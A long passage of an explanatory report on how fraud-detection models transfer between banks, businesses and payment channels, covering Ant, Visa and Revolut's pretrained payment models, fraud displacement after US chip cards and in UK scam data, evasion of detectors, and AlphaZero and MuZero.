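Pereira and colleagues repeated the experiment on Bank Account Fraud (BAF), a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications. Here models trained only on other domains did as well as local ones. The local models started significantly worse, gained about 2 points of recall per update, and caught up only towards the end.

The explanation probably lies in how the researchers made the domains. BAF has no separate institutions, so they created four by resampling. For each domain, they picked one application at random as an anchor and included every other application with a probability that falls with its distance from the anchor:

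P(included) = e^(−λδ)

Here δ is the distance, computed from the features, and λ sets how quickly the probability falls as distance grows. An application has a 61% chance of inclusion when λδ is 0.5 and a 5% chance when it is 3. Each domain therefore has its own mix of applicants. But the chance of inclusion depends only on the features, not the label, so applications with the same features are equally risky in every domain. This sampling produces covariate shift without concept drift, which is the easier case for a borrowed model.

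The researchers then altered some features differently in each domain, such as by rescaling a number or changing how often a category occurs. These changes can disturb the link between features and fraud, but evidently not enough to give local models an advantage. The researchers also made the same kinds of changes to the data from the four real institutions. Since the changes did so little harm on BAF, most of the gap between those institutions probably comes from real differences between them.

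The BAF result is a fair guide for a bank that opens a branch in another region and keeps its systems and its definition of fraud. It is little help to a bank that buys a model trained elsewhere. Even on BAF, the result did not hold in one of the 128 experiments, where the local models eventually beat all the others.

### Learning from payments without labels

A new business has few labels, but it collects payment data from its first day. Ant's researchers therefore pretrain a model on unlabelled payment histories and use labels only to adapt it. Companies call this a foundation model because many tasks can start from the same pretrained base.

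Ant's model, named after its merchant-payments brand Antom, has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses about 1.7 billion of them for any one task. Its sequence part processes the payment histories of the customer, card and device, with a separate network for each. Its tabular part processes columns that describe the current payment and the business, much like the features in Worldline's detector. Its graph part represents each user by an account profile and links to other users, which helps when a customer's own record looks ordinary but their connections do not. A further network combines the outputs of the three parts into a risk score.

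Ant has not published the full design, but Han and colleagues explain in *TRIDENT-Seq* how the sequence part learns:

1. Take a past payment history and split it into the older 60% of payments and the rest.
2. Summarise the later payments in 24 numbers, which cover the amounts, the timing and how often details such as the card or device changed.
3. Give the network the older payments and a set of candidate summaries, one from the same history and the others from different histories.
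4. Adjust the network so that it gives the matching summary a higher score than the others.

For each history, the training program tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log( e^(s₀/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ) )

The score s₀ is the similarity between the older payments and their true continuation. The sum runs over all the candidates, including the true one, and τ is a constant set to 0.2. If the true continuation scores 0.8 and two others score 0.4 and 0.2, the network assigns the true one a probability of 84%, and the loss is 0.17. If the true one scores 0.4 and the others stay the same, the probability drops to 42% and the loss rises to 0.86.

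The results depended heavily on the choice of candidates. If one customer makes three payments a month and another makes 300, a network can match their histories by volume alone, without learning how they use their cards. The researchers therefore restricted the candidates to histories with a similar number of payments, similar amounts and similar timing. With random candidates, the share of fraud caught at AlipayHK fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. They trained each version only once, but the gap is large.

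How the network reads a payment also matters for transfer. It uses a mathematical rule to convert each card number, device or other category into a fixed pattern of bits, so it needs no list of known values. A card it has never encountered gets a new pattern, and a switch from one card to another shows up as a change of pattern. PANTHER, a rival model that uses fixed lists of known values, did worse at one of Ant's merchants than a network with no pretraining, although the two designs also differ in other ways.

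For the graph part, Han and colleagues alter some links between users and train the network to give each user a similar representation before and after the change. They also train it to reconstruct how many links of each kind a user has.

Ant then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each business, using that business's labelled payments. Fine-tuning adjusts the sequence part and leaves the graph part fixed. The tabular part has no pretraining and learns entirely during fine-tuning. That makes sense because its columns are the ones most likely to differ between businesses, but a new business has to supply enough labels to train it.

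### How much the pretraining helped

In the most direct test of transfer, Han and colleagues left one business's histories out of pretraining, then fine-tuned the model on that business's labels. It did 34.5% better than the same network trained from scratch on the same labels. The gain was still 34.2% after the researchers removed a few accounts with a great deal of fraud, which could have produced such a result. They don't name the business or the measure behind these percentages, but they report that AUC, which measures the quality of the whole ranking, rose by 0.05.

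The low-label experiments are easier to interpret. They used only payment histories, so they test only the sequence part of the model. The table shows recall among the 0.5% of payments ranked riskiest, the share on which Ant intervenes. A random ranking would score 0.5%. The tree model is XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, trained on risk indicators that Ant had developed over several years.

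| Recall at 0.5% | Merchant A | Merchant B | AlipayHK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree model, all labels | 6.3% | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| No pretraining, all labels | 7.8% | 8.1% | 10.4% |
| Pretrained, 10% of labels | 6.6% | 9.1% | 27.8% |
| Pretrained, 25% of labels | 8.3% | 10.2% | – |
| Pretrained, all labels | 9.6% | 14.3% | 28.3% |

With a quarter of the labels, the pretrained network did better at both merchants than an identical network trained on all the labels without pretraining. AlipayHK benefited most, probably because its customers have long histories. With a tenth of AlipayHK's labels, which included only 76 frauds, the pretrained network caught more than twice as much fraud as the one without pretraining did with all 732.

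The researchers used more labelled frauds than those 76. They also used a separate validation set, kept at full size throughout, to choose the learning rate and decide which version of each network to keep. At AlipayHK, this set contained 807 frauds, more than the entire training set. A business with only 76 labelled frauds would have to make those choices with much less information.

Pretraining didn't always help. With 1% of Merchant A's labels, the pretrained network caught 3.3% of fraud and the network trained from scratch caught 4.8%. That looks like negative transfer in the situation where a new business would most want help, but the pretrained network's results varied so much between runs that the difference may be chance.

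Ant's researchers also tested whether histories from one merchant could help another. They pretrained networks on equal numbers of histories from Merchant A (a global online marketplace), Merchant B or a mixture, then fine-tuned each network for both merchants. Average precision (AP) summarises how many alarms are correct from the top of the ranking down. It is low throughout because fraud is rare.

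| Target | Pretraining histories | AP, 10% of labels | Recall, 10% | AP, 25% of labels | Recall, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant A | None | 0.307% | 4.79% | 0.359% | 5.68% |
| Merchant A | A | 0.399% | 5.97% | 0.436% | 7.85% |
| Merchant A | B | 0.367% | 5.96% | 0.466% | 8.70% |
| Merchant A | A and B | 0.333% | 6.46% | 0.451% | 7.98% |
| Merchant B | None | 0.348% | 4.67% | 0.410% | 5.04% |
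| Merchant B | B | 0.486% | 6.13% | 0.510% | 7.86% |
| Merchant B | A | 0.579% | 8.67% | 0.432% | 6.94% |
| Merchant B | A and B | 0.432% | 7.15% | 0.638% | 9.05% |

Pretraining on the other merchant's histories always beat no pretraining on these two measures. With 10% of Merchant B's labels, Merchant A's histories helped even more than Merchant B's own. The researchers suggest this is because Merchant A's histories are richer, averaging 29.5 payments each, compared with 7.8 for Merchant B's.

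The advantage did not hold with 25% of the labels. Merchant A's histories raised Merchant B's AP only from 0.410% to 0.432%, and Merchant B's own histories raised it more. Combining the two merchants' histories also gave mixed results. With 10% of the labels, it lowered AP at both merchants compared with using each merchant's own histories.

Some of these differences are probably noise. When the model was pretrained on Merchant A's histories, its recall on Merchant B fell from 8.67% to 6.94% as the number of labels rose, and more labels should not make a model worse. Each figure is an average of three fine-tuning runs from a single pretrained network. *TRIDENT-Seq* also reports AUC for the same experiments, and by that measure pretraining on the other merchant did worse than no pretraining in two of the four comparisons. Such pretraining seems to improve the top of the ranking, where Ant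 intervenes, more reliably than the rest.

### Four months of live payments

From June 8 to October 14, 2026, Ant randomly assigned each of about 28 million live payments, 30% of the platform's traffic, to its new model or one of two older ones, a regularly refitted tree model and a neural network. All three followed the same business rules and could intervene on 0.5% of payments. The new model's loss rate, the money lost after disputes as a share of successful payments, was 37.88% lower than the tree model's and 24.07% lower than the older network's.

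To avoid losing the labels of blocked payments, Ant tested the models in two stages for one group of merchants. For the first eight weeks, the models scored payments without blocking any. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored as riskiest contained 29.8% of the fraud, compared with 7.4% for the tree model and 16.5% for the older network. In the second stage, all three models intervened, and the new model's chargeback rate was 28% lower than the tree model's (95% confidence interval, 11% to 42%).

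The researchers stopped counting losses on October 25, when many disputes over recent payments had yet to arrive. This affects all three models, so it probably changes the size of the gap more than its direction.

The live test is strong evidence that the new system is better than the old ones, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from transfer, because Ant did not include a version without pretraining. The offline results give a rough idea. At Merchant B, replacing the tree model with a network without pretraining raised recall from 6.9% to 8.1%, and adding pretraining raised it to 14.3%. At Merchant A, pretraining accounted for only about half of the total gain.

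It is also unclear how much the three-part design contributed. Ant's researchers report the same live test, with the same figures, for the full Antom model in one paper and for TRIDENT-Seq, which uses only payment histories, in the other. A separate offline test does support combining the parts, since removing the graph part cut recall from 10.1% to 5.5% and removing the sequence part cut it to 1.8%.

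Han and colleagues also trained the model to route payments, which means choosing the channel most likely to complete each one. The success rate was 2.16% higher than with Ant's existing routing model. The model can therefore be useful for a task other than fraud, but they give no details of the test and don't compare the model with one trained from scratch for routing.

### Similar models at Visa and Revolut

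*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model from Visa, trained on about 6 billion payments by 30 million cardholders. The model learns by predicting each cardholder's next payment, including the merchant, the amount and payment-network signals such as whether the payment was approved. On past data, it detected abnormal behaviour 111% better than Visa's deployed system, by an in-house measure that Visa keeps confidential.

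A version trained only to detect abnormal behaviour already achieved most of that gain. It was 96% better than the deployed system, and sharing the model with the other prediction tasks added about 8%. The shared model was more useful for recommending merchants. Yeh and colleagues fed its internal representations of customers and merchants to a recommendation system, which did 104% better on average than one that learned its representations for recommendation alone.

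*TransactionGPT* (2025), also from Visa, describes a design that connects three networks, one for columns made for a particular task, one for the basic facts of each payment, and one for the order of payments. The design did 22% better than a production model at detecting anomalies. Visa also used it to predict restaurant visits and the type of merchant a customer would pay next, but trained it separately on each dataset. The results show that the design is general, but leave open whether one trained model could do all three jobs.

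Revolut, a British financial technology company, has gone furthest in sharing one trained model between tasks. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) pretrained the model on 24 billion events from 26 million users in 111 countries, including payments, trades, messages and taps in the app. During pretraining, the model is trained to fill in hidden parts of a customer's record, from single values to whole events. For each new task, the researchers adjust a small set of additional weights, equal to 2% to 4% of the model's size.

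They tested it on six tasks, including fraud detection, credit scoring and product recommendation. The medium-sized model's recall on fraud was 66% higher than that of Revolut's specialised model, and 17% higher than that of the same network trained from scratch. If we set the specialised model's recall at 100, the network scores about 142 without pretraining and 166 with it. So here, too, much of the improvement comes from the new network and its richer inputs, and the rest from transfer. Pretraining added less than half a percent when predicting which customers would be profitable.

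### Where single histories fall short

PRAGMA did badly at detecting money laundering. Its F0.5 score, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision, was 47.1% lower than that of Revolut's existing system. Ostroukhov and colleagues give two reasons. Revolut had enough labelled cases to train a specialised model well, so pretraining could add less. More importantly, money launderers move funds through many accounts, and PRAGMA processes each customer's record separately, while the existing system uses features that describe the network of accounts.

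The test was somewhat unfair to PRAGMA, because the researchers kept the pretrained model frozen and trained only a simple linear classifier on its output. Fine-tuning would probably have helped, since on fraud it improved the largest model's precision by 24% and recall by 13% over the same kind of classifier. But PRAGMA would need an 89% improvement to catch up on money laundering, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to be enough.

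Money-laundering detection can transfer to a new country. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) describes a detector that learns from the network of transactions and tests it on countries left out of its training. Performance in the omitted country fell only modestly. When the researchers left out the largest market, detection improved in some of the others, including Germany and Italy. PRAGMA lacked this kind of information about links between accounts, which Ant's graph part is meant to supply.

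### How far the domain has widened

A random forest at Worldline learned from one stream of payments and gave one kind of score. The newer models cover a wider domain, since they can start from the same pretrained base at several businesses and in some cases for several tasks, from blocking fraud to recommending a shop. But Ant still fine-tunes a separate copy for each business on local labels. None of these experiments shows how well a pretrained model would detect fraud at a new business before any labels arrive.

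The companies also work within their own data. Ant pretrained its model mainly on Ant's payments and fine-tuned it for Ant's businesses, which record events in the same format. Revolut and Visa did the same with their own data. Moving a model between companies would bring back the differences in columns and labelling that a shared format removes. Of the fraud studies here, only the one by Pereira and colleagues tested transfer between real financial institutions, and labels borrowed from another institution stopped being useful within weeks.

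A small lender may have too little data to pretrain a model like PRAGMA. Wu and Huang (2026), in *CADENCE*, had 47 million bank transactions from small businesses, which was far too few. They instead built a network of 2.7 million parameters to predict when a business will next pay or be paid by a given company. To process company names and payment descriptions, the network uses language models trained on ordinary text, which may already contain the fact that Gusto is a payroll processor. This knowledge helped most with companies that appeared only a few times in the data.

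Pretraining on language is the one clear example here of useful knowledge from outside finance, and its value depends on the task. When Ostroukhov and colleagues added a pretrained language model to PRAGMA, the main credit-scoring measure rose by 16.1%. On fraud, precision rose by 3.8% and recall fell by 0.7%. Product recommendation got 6.4% worse.

There is much less evidence of transfer in the other direction. Ant's researchers tested their method, which adds graph information, on product reviews from Amazon and Yelp, where it ranked first and second among ten methods. This tested the method on new data, but not the model they had trained on payments. All the tests of trained models are within payments and banking, and none includes even a related problem such as insurance fraud.

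## Fraud that shifts to another payment channel

A fraud model checks only the payments that its engineers connect to it, however well it transfers between banks. If a bank makes one kind of theft harder, thieves can switch to another, which is known as displacement. The detector on the old channel then has less fraud to find and may seem to be succeeding, even if total losses haven't changed.

### Chip cards in the United States

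The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip generates a new code for each payment, which makes copied chip data almost useless. But chips don't protect online payments, where the buyer usually types in the card number.

American card networks encouraged the switch to chips by changing who pays for fraud. From October 1, 2015, if a thief used a counterfeit of a chip card in a shop that had no chip terminal, the shop bore the loss instead of the bank that issued the card. The share of in-person spending that used chips rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, give the Federal Reserve's figures for fraud in those two years:

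| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote card fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | $15.45 | $18.71 |

In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion and remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, which is consistent with displacement, although growth in remote spending explains about a third of the rise. Dividing the fraud by the fraud rate shows that remote spending grew from about $2.20 trillion to $2.44 trillion. At the 2015 fraud rate, the higher spending would have produced $3.77 billion of fraud, about $0.37 billion more than in 2015. The other $0.80 billion of the increase comes from the higher fraud rate.

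Even that $0.80 billion is probably not all displacement, because remote fraud was becoming more common before the switch. In a separate survey of banks, the remote fraud rate for debit cards rose by $6.44 per $10,000 between 2012 and 2015, or about $2.15 a year. If the rate for all cards had kept rising at that pace, only about $0.27 billion could be displacement. This estimate is rough because it applies a debit card trend to credit cards too. Gerdes and colleagues also warn against inferring much from two years of data.

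A longer series gives even less support for a sudden move of fraud online. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) tracked debit cards on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks. Remote fraud rose from $14.30 per $10,000 in 2013 to $16.90 in 2015, then by less than $2 over the next two years, so it grew no faster after the switch than before. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) found that disputes over remote fraud became more common for some types of merchant but less common overall, probably because its data included too few of the relevant payments.

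Many other countries did have a surge in remote fraud when they adopted chips in the 2000s. Hayashi suggests that American companies had better defences against remote fraud by the time they switched. Thieves in the United States also had less reason to give up in-store fraud, because a terminal that can't read a card's chip may fall back on the magnetic stripe, and most chip cards on the big networks don't require a PIN.

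The figures for in-person fraud support this second explanation. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that counterfeit fraud on the big debit networks fell from $9.00 per $10,000 in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, but was back at $9.10 by 2021. Fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled between 2015 and 2021. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2026) puts all in-person fraud on these networks at $14.20 per $10,000 in 2023, compared with $1.00 for cards in Australia and $0.70 in the European Economic Area. Displacement may be greatest where the old channel closes fully, and in the United States in-person fraud remained partly open.

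Over longer periods, the growth of online shopping matters more. The value of remote debit purchases on the big networks increased fivefold between 2011 and 2021, so fraud on them would have increased fivefold even at a constant rate. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* report shows that remote purchases grew from 9.6% of debit payments in 2009 to 34.4% in 2023. Remote payments are riskier, so this covariate shift alone raises the average fraud rate.

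Whatever the cause, a detector for shop payments can't respond to a rise in online fraud. Daily retraining would keep it up to date with fraud in shops, but its labels wouldn't cover online purchases, where losses were growing. A bank that measured success only by shop fraud would have counted the $0.77 billion fall and missed the larger increase elsewhere.

### Payments that the customer authorises

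A thief who can't get past a bank's security can persuade the customer to make the payment instead. In Britain this is called authorised push payment fraud. The real customer logs in with the right password on their usual phone, so the checks on device and identity find nothing wrong.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, shows how losses have moved between kinds of fraud:

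| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | £137.3m | £67.9m | £55.5m |
| False invoices and payment instructions | £56.7m | £43.1m | £41.3m |
| Investment scams | £171.7m | £158.1m | £221.5m |
| Purchase scams | £64.1m | £98.7m | £118.1m |
| Advance fee scams | £32.1m | £35.3m | £58.4m |
| Romance scams | £30.9m | £31.8m | £39.2m |
| All authorised scams, including other types | £583.2m | £484.0m | £576.4m |
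| All unauthorised fraud | £730.4m | £744.2m | £703.4m |

The scams in the first two rows redirect money that the customer meant for someone else. Banks can often interrupt these by checking whether the payee's name matches the account, or by warning that a real bank would never ask a customer to move money to a "safe account". But in investment, purchase, advance fee and romance scams, the customer intends to pay the person who receives the money. The name therefore matches the account, and a customer who trusts the payee is likely to ignore a warning.

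Such scams often begin with small payments. The average romance scam in 2025 involved 9.7 payments of about £640 each. A detector that compares each payment with the customer's history may not flag the first one. Once it goes through, the payee is no longer new, and each further payment makes the next, larger one look more normal. The features that help a detector adapt to a customer's changing habits can therefore also help a patient scammer.

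Better security may have pushed some criminals from unauthorised fraud into scams. But even if the entire £41 million fall in unauthorised losses in 2025 had shifted to scams, it would explain less than half of the £92 million rise in scam losses. Part of that rise comes from payments made in earlier years, because UK Finance counts a scam when it is confirmed, and victims of investment scams can take years to realise what has happened.

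In October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring payment firms to reimburse most scam victims. An evaluation it commissioned found that scam losses were falling. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* reports that losses through Faster Payments, the main system for instant bank transfers, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the change.

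The PSR explains that the two sources measure different things. Frontier Economics dates a scam by when the payment was made, and UK Finance by when the firm closes the claim. UK Finance also includes payments that the reimbursement rule doesn't cover, such as transfers abroad. Both trends could therefore be real. Some scammers could also have responded to the rule by asking for payments it doesn't cover, but we can't tell from these totals whether they did.

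The rule gave firms a strong financial reason to improve detection. In the first 18 months, firms reimbursed 88% of the money lost to scams covered by the rule, a total of £316 million, according to the PSR (2026). Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that firms had strengthened their controls since 2023, and that the rule was a significant reason but not the only one. Firms with a history of high fraud improved the most, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the findings, *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026).

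Banks have also begun to check more than the payment itself. According to an article published by UK Finance, monitoring devices and transactions is no longer enough, and banks must look for signs that someone is manipulating the customer. Some banks now receive real-time signals from mobile networks that help them detect scams, and the industry keeps a shared list of registered investment firms.

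Bank clerks are sometimes the best fraud detectors. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering came to their branch because the company wanted another £15,000. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the roofers after finding them waiting outside in their van, a detail no payment record would have shown. Calls like this one prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025.

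Scams in which the account holder authorises the payment can also disappear from the data. Gerdes and colleagues count only payments made without the account holder's permission, so an American thief who switched from stealing card numbers to tricking customers into paying would lower their measure of payment fraud. If a bank labelled its training data by the same definition, the model would learn to classify scam payments as genuine.

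### Purchases made by AI agents

Detectors could also face a change in how honest customers shop. An AI agent shopping for someone may make a purchase from an unfamiliar computer at three in the morning, a few seconds after opening the shop's website. Such signs of automation have helped detect fraud because few genuine customers behaved that way.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 payments a day that look automated, and 200 of them are fraudulent. That 20% fraud rate is high enough to justify checking them all. If AI agents then add 9,000 genuine purchases a day with the same features, the rate falls to 2%. A detector trained on the old data would still flag them all, and its false alarms would rise from 800 a day to 9,800. This is concept drift for that group of payments, even though the fraudsters' behavior hasn't changed.

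Retraining would correct the risk estimate but wouldn't help the model find the 200 frauds among 10,000 similar payments. For that, it would need new inputs, such as a reliable record of which agent made the purchase and what the customer had allowed it to buy. These inputs wouldn't stop a fake shop from deceiving the agent, and the resulting payment would have valid permission, as in an authorised scam.

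The size of the problem is hard to judge from official figures because they don't count purchases by AI agents separately. UK Finance divides authorised scams between branch, internet, telephone and mobile banking, and the Federal Reserve divides payments into in-person and remote. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-prevention companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin predict that AI agents will greatly help criminals, but they mean agents that criminals use themselves, and both companies sell defences against such attacks. They also recommend monitoring how customers use their devices, which would provide little information if an agent did the shopping.

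### Evasion and poisoning

Thieves can escape a channel's detector without leaving the channel. They can change their payments so that the current model scores them as safe, which is called evasion, or corrupt the examples the next model will learn from, which is called data poisoning.

Criminals can poison a model's training data without access to the bank's computers. Banks label undisputed payments as genuine, so criminals can add misleading examples by making payments that nobody will dispute. Han and colleagues describe a related tactic, account nurturing, in which criminals build up routine-looking activity on an account before misusing it. Their immediate aim is to evade the current model, but the harmless payments can also end up in the next model's training data.

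Evasion is difficult to detect from the inputs because fraud is such a small part of them. The overall distribution of payments is a weighted average:

P(X) = π P(X | fraud) + (1 − π) P(X | genuine)

At Worldline, the share of payments that were fraudulent, π, was 0.24%. Suppose 10% of genuine payments are for electronics and no fraudulent payments are. If every thief then switched to electronics, the fraud would have changed completely, but electronics' share of all payments would rise only from 9.98% to 10.22%. A weekend sale could easily change the input statistics more than that.

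If thieves copy genuine customers closely enough, the inputs may not change measurably. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested a monitor on public card transactions, and it missed changes in fraud that did not alter the inputs, as Solozobov's monitors did on loan data.

Some evasion is visible in payment histories because thieves react to the detector's decisions. Han and colleagues examined how the pretrained Antom model represented 2,880 payment histories and found a group of 374 that consisted mostly of evasion. In 95.6% of the 361 cases in this group where someone changed their approach after a rejection, the person tried the same merchant again, compared with 70.7% of 916 cases outside the group. The median gap before the next attempt was 4.8 minutes in the group and 22.8 hours outside it.

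In one example, the person changed cards after the first rejection and changed both the card and the device after the second. The third attempt succeeded, two minutes after the first. Daily retraining would have been too slow to respond, but a model that takes recent rejections as input can respond immediately, without further training.

The researchers chose this group for its unusual behaviour, so these figures don't show how thieves in general respond to a rejection. The comparison cases also included legitimate customers whose behaviour looked similar. Still, the figures suggest that thieves often respond to a block by first trying again in the same place, which gives a detector a chance to notice. AI agents could weaken this clue too, if genuine ones retry failed purchases within seconds.

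### Shared data and cross-channel models

Banks could respond by widening the detector's domain. If one model received card payments, transfers and warnings from other companies, it would still cover a thief who changed channels. For example, an unusual card payment in the morning could make a large transfer by the same customer in the afternoon look more suspicious.

Some evidence suggests that sharing data helps detect fraud. When UK Finance shared intelligence with a major online platform, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts. This matters because 66% of scam cases start online and another 17% start by phone or text, outside the banks. Within Ant's card business, adding links between users also helped the Antom model find fraud that a single customer's history would not show.

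However, the measured savings are small compared with total fraud losses. UK Finance's members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, which saved £4.9 million, while fraud losses that year were £1.28 billion. The advert trial measured how many adverts the platform found but didn't measure how much money this saved customers. UK Finance also has an interest in the result, since it wants technology and telecoms companies to pay more of the cost of fraud.

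The case for cross-channel models is even weaker. Ant's live test covered only card payments, so it can't show whether the model would still detect a thief who switched from cards to bank transfers. In the experiments by Pereira and colleagues, labels from other banks stopped being useful within weeks, even though all the banks were trying to detect the same general kind of fraud. A model that combined channels would also need labels from each one, and labels for investment scams can take years to arrive.

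Strengthening defences in the new channel has a better record. Hayashi notes that Australia and France reduced remote card fraud after introducing measures such as stronger identity checks and real-time monitoring. In Britain, total card fraud fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025 even though thieves could move between channels, so displacement didn't cancel out all the gains.

Those defences reduced fraud, but they also changed it. British criminals now trick customers into revealing the one-time passcodes that protect online purchases. The average loss per case of remote card fraud fell from £300 to £132 over a decade, while the number of cases reached a record 3.2 million in 2025. A detector that had learned to look for large purchases would have needed retraining.

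## AlphaZero: one learning method, a separate player for each game

Unlike fraud, a board game doesn't change while a program trains on it. AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero defeated a leading program in each game.

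### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for every move, a first guess at which moves are worth examining. It also returns a value v, an estimate of how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. A loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1.

The search builds a tree of positions that could follow from the current one. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the first paper on the system. Each simulation has three steps:

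1. Start at the current position and keep following the move with the highest search score, until the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Add that position to the tree and run the network on it.
3. Use the network's value for the new position to update the average value of every move on the path.

The search score rewards moves that have turned out well so far, and also promising moves that the search has hardly tried. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives a simple form of it, used in a Go program called KataGo that builds on AlphaZero's method:

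score = Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and n is the number of simulations that have included it. N is the total number of simulations for all moves from that position, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has run 50 simulations from a position. Move A has an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.2 and 30 visits, so its score is 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.2 × 7.07 / 31 = 0.57. Move B has an average value of 0.45, a probability of 0.5 and 20 visits, so its score is 0.45 + 1.5 × 0.5 × 7.07 / 21 = 0.70. The search tries B next, even though A has the better average. Every visit to B shrinks its bonus, and if neither average changed, A would overtake B after 28 more visits to B.

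In a match, AlphaZero then plays the move that the search tried most often. In training it also plays other moves, because otherwise it might never discover a good move that the network had underrated. Early in a game, it picks moves at random, with probabilities proportional to how often the search tried them. It also adds random noise to the network's move probabilities for the current position.

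### How it learns from its own games

The network starts with random weights, so the first games are random too. For every position in a finished game, AlphaZero stores the final result, z, and the share of simulations that the search gave each move, π. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty for large weights

The first term is small when the network's value v is close to the actual result. The second is small when the network's probability for each move, p(a), is close to that move's share of the search.

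Suppose AlphaZero won a game from a position that the network had valued at 0.2. The first term is then 0.64. The network had given three moves probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the search spent 75%, 19% and 6% of its simulations on them, so the second term is 0.96. If training raises the value to 0.6 and changes the probabilities to 70%, 20% and 10%, the two terms fall to 0.16 and 0.71.

AlphaZero's search looks ahead, so it usually picks better moves than the network's first guess. Training brings the first guess closer to the search's choice, so the next search starts from a better guess. This process uses no examples of human play.

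AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. A Go position stays equivalent when rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero used this to get eight training examples from every position. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forward, so Silver and colleagues left this step out of the general method. AlphaZero still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, so the more general method didn't weaken play in Go.

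### Results and what people supplied

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| Result | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | Won 91.2% of games | Won 61% of games |
| Board encoding | 119 grids of 8 × 8 | 362 grids of 9 × 9 | 17 grids of 19 × 19 |
| Moves in the output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that each relied on features and search techniques designed for its own game. Stockfish searched about 60 million positions per second, a thousand times as many as AlphaZero.

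The training times were short because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games. A single chip would have needed about five years to generate the games for the nine hours of chess training, and about 178 years for the thirteen days of Go training.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game from random weights, so nothing AlphaZero learned about chess helped it learn shogi. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) concludes that AlphaZero did not achieve transfer in the strict sense, since a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. Without changes, the shogi network could not play Go at all, because its input grids differ from those used for Go and it has no outputs for most points on a Go board.

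The middle layers have the same design in every game, so engineers could copy the trained layers from a chess network into a shogi network and measure whether it learned faster. AlphaZero's published results don't include this test, so they don't show how much transfer was possible. *Learning to Play* suggests that the structure of the network must contain some element of general learning. But people chose that structure as part of the method, before training began.

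People also supplied several things for each game:

- **The rules.** AlphaZero had a perfect simulator, which worked out the position after every move in the search, listed the legal moves, and recognised when a game was over and who had won.
- **The board encoding.** In chess, separate grids mark where each player's pawns, knights and other pieces stand in the last eight positions. Further grids record facts that the board doesn't show, such as whether a player may still castle.
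- **The move encoding.** For each of the 64 squares, a chess network has 73 outputs: 56 for moving in a straight line, 8 for a knight's jump and 9 for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. Shogi players can return captured pieces to the board, so a shogi network needs outputs that a chess network lacks.

The researchers also scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves and set a maximum length for chess and shogi games. Encoding chess and shogi moves as a plain list slowed training slightly but left the final strength almost the same. Most of the skill therefore came from self-play, but someone had to describe each game to the program before training could start.

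### What MuZero learned for itself

AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, could search without a simulator. It used three learned functions, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. The first converts the board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. The third estimates the move probabilities and the value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board.

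The search then moves from one hidden state to the next. In training, MuZero predicts five moves ahead, and the training program compares these predictions with what the search recommended and what happened in the game. The hidden state only has to lead to accurate predictions of moves, values and rewards, so it doesn't have to correspond to a real board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set new records on a collection of 57 Atari video games. AlphaZero's design was unsuitable for these games because players score points throughout and do not take turns with an opponent.

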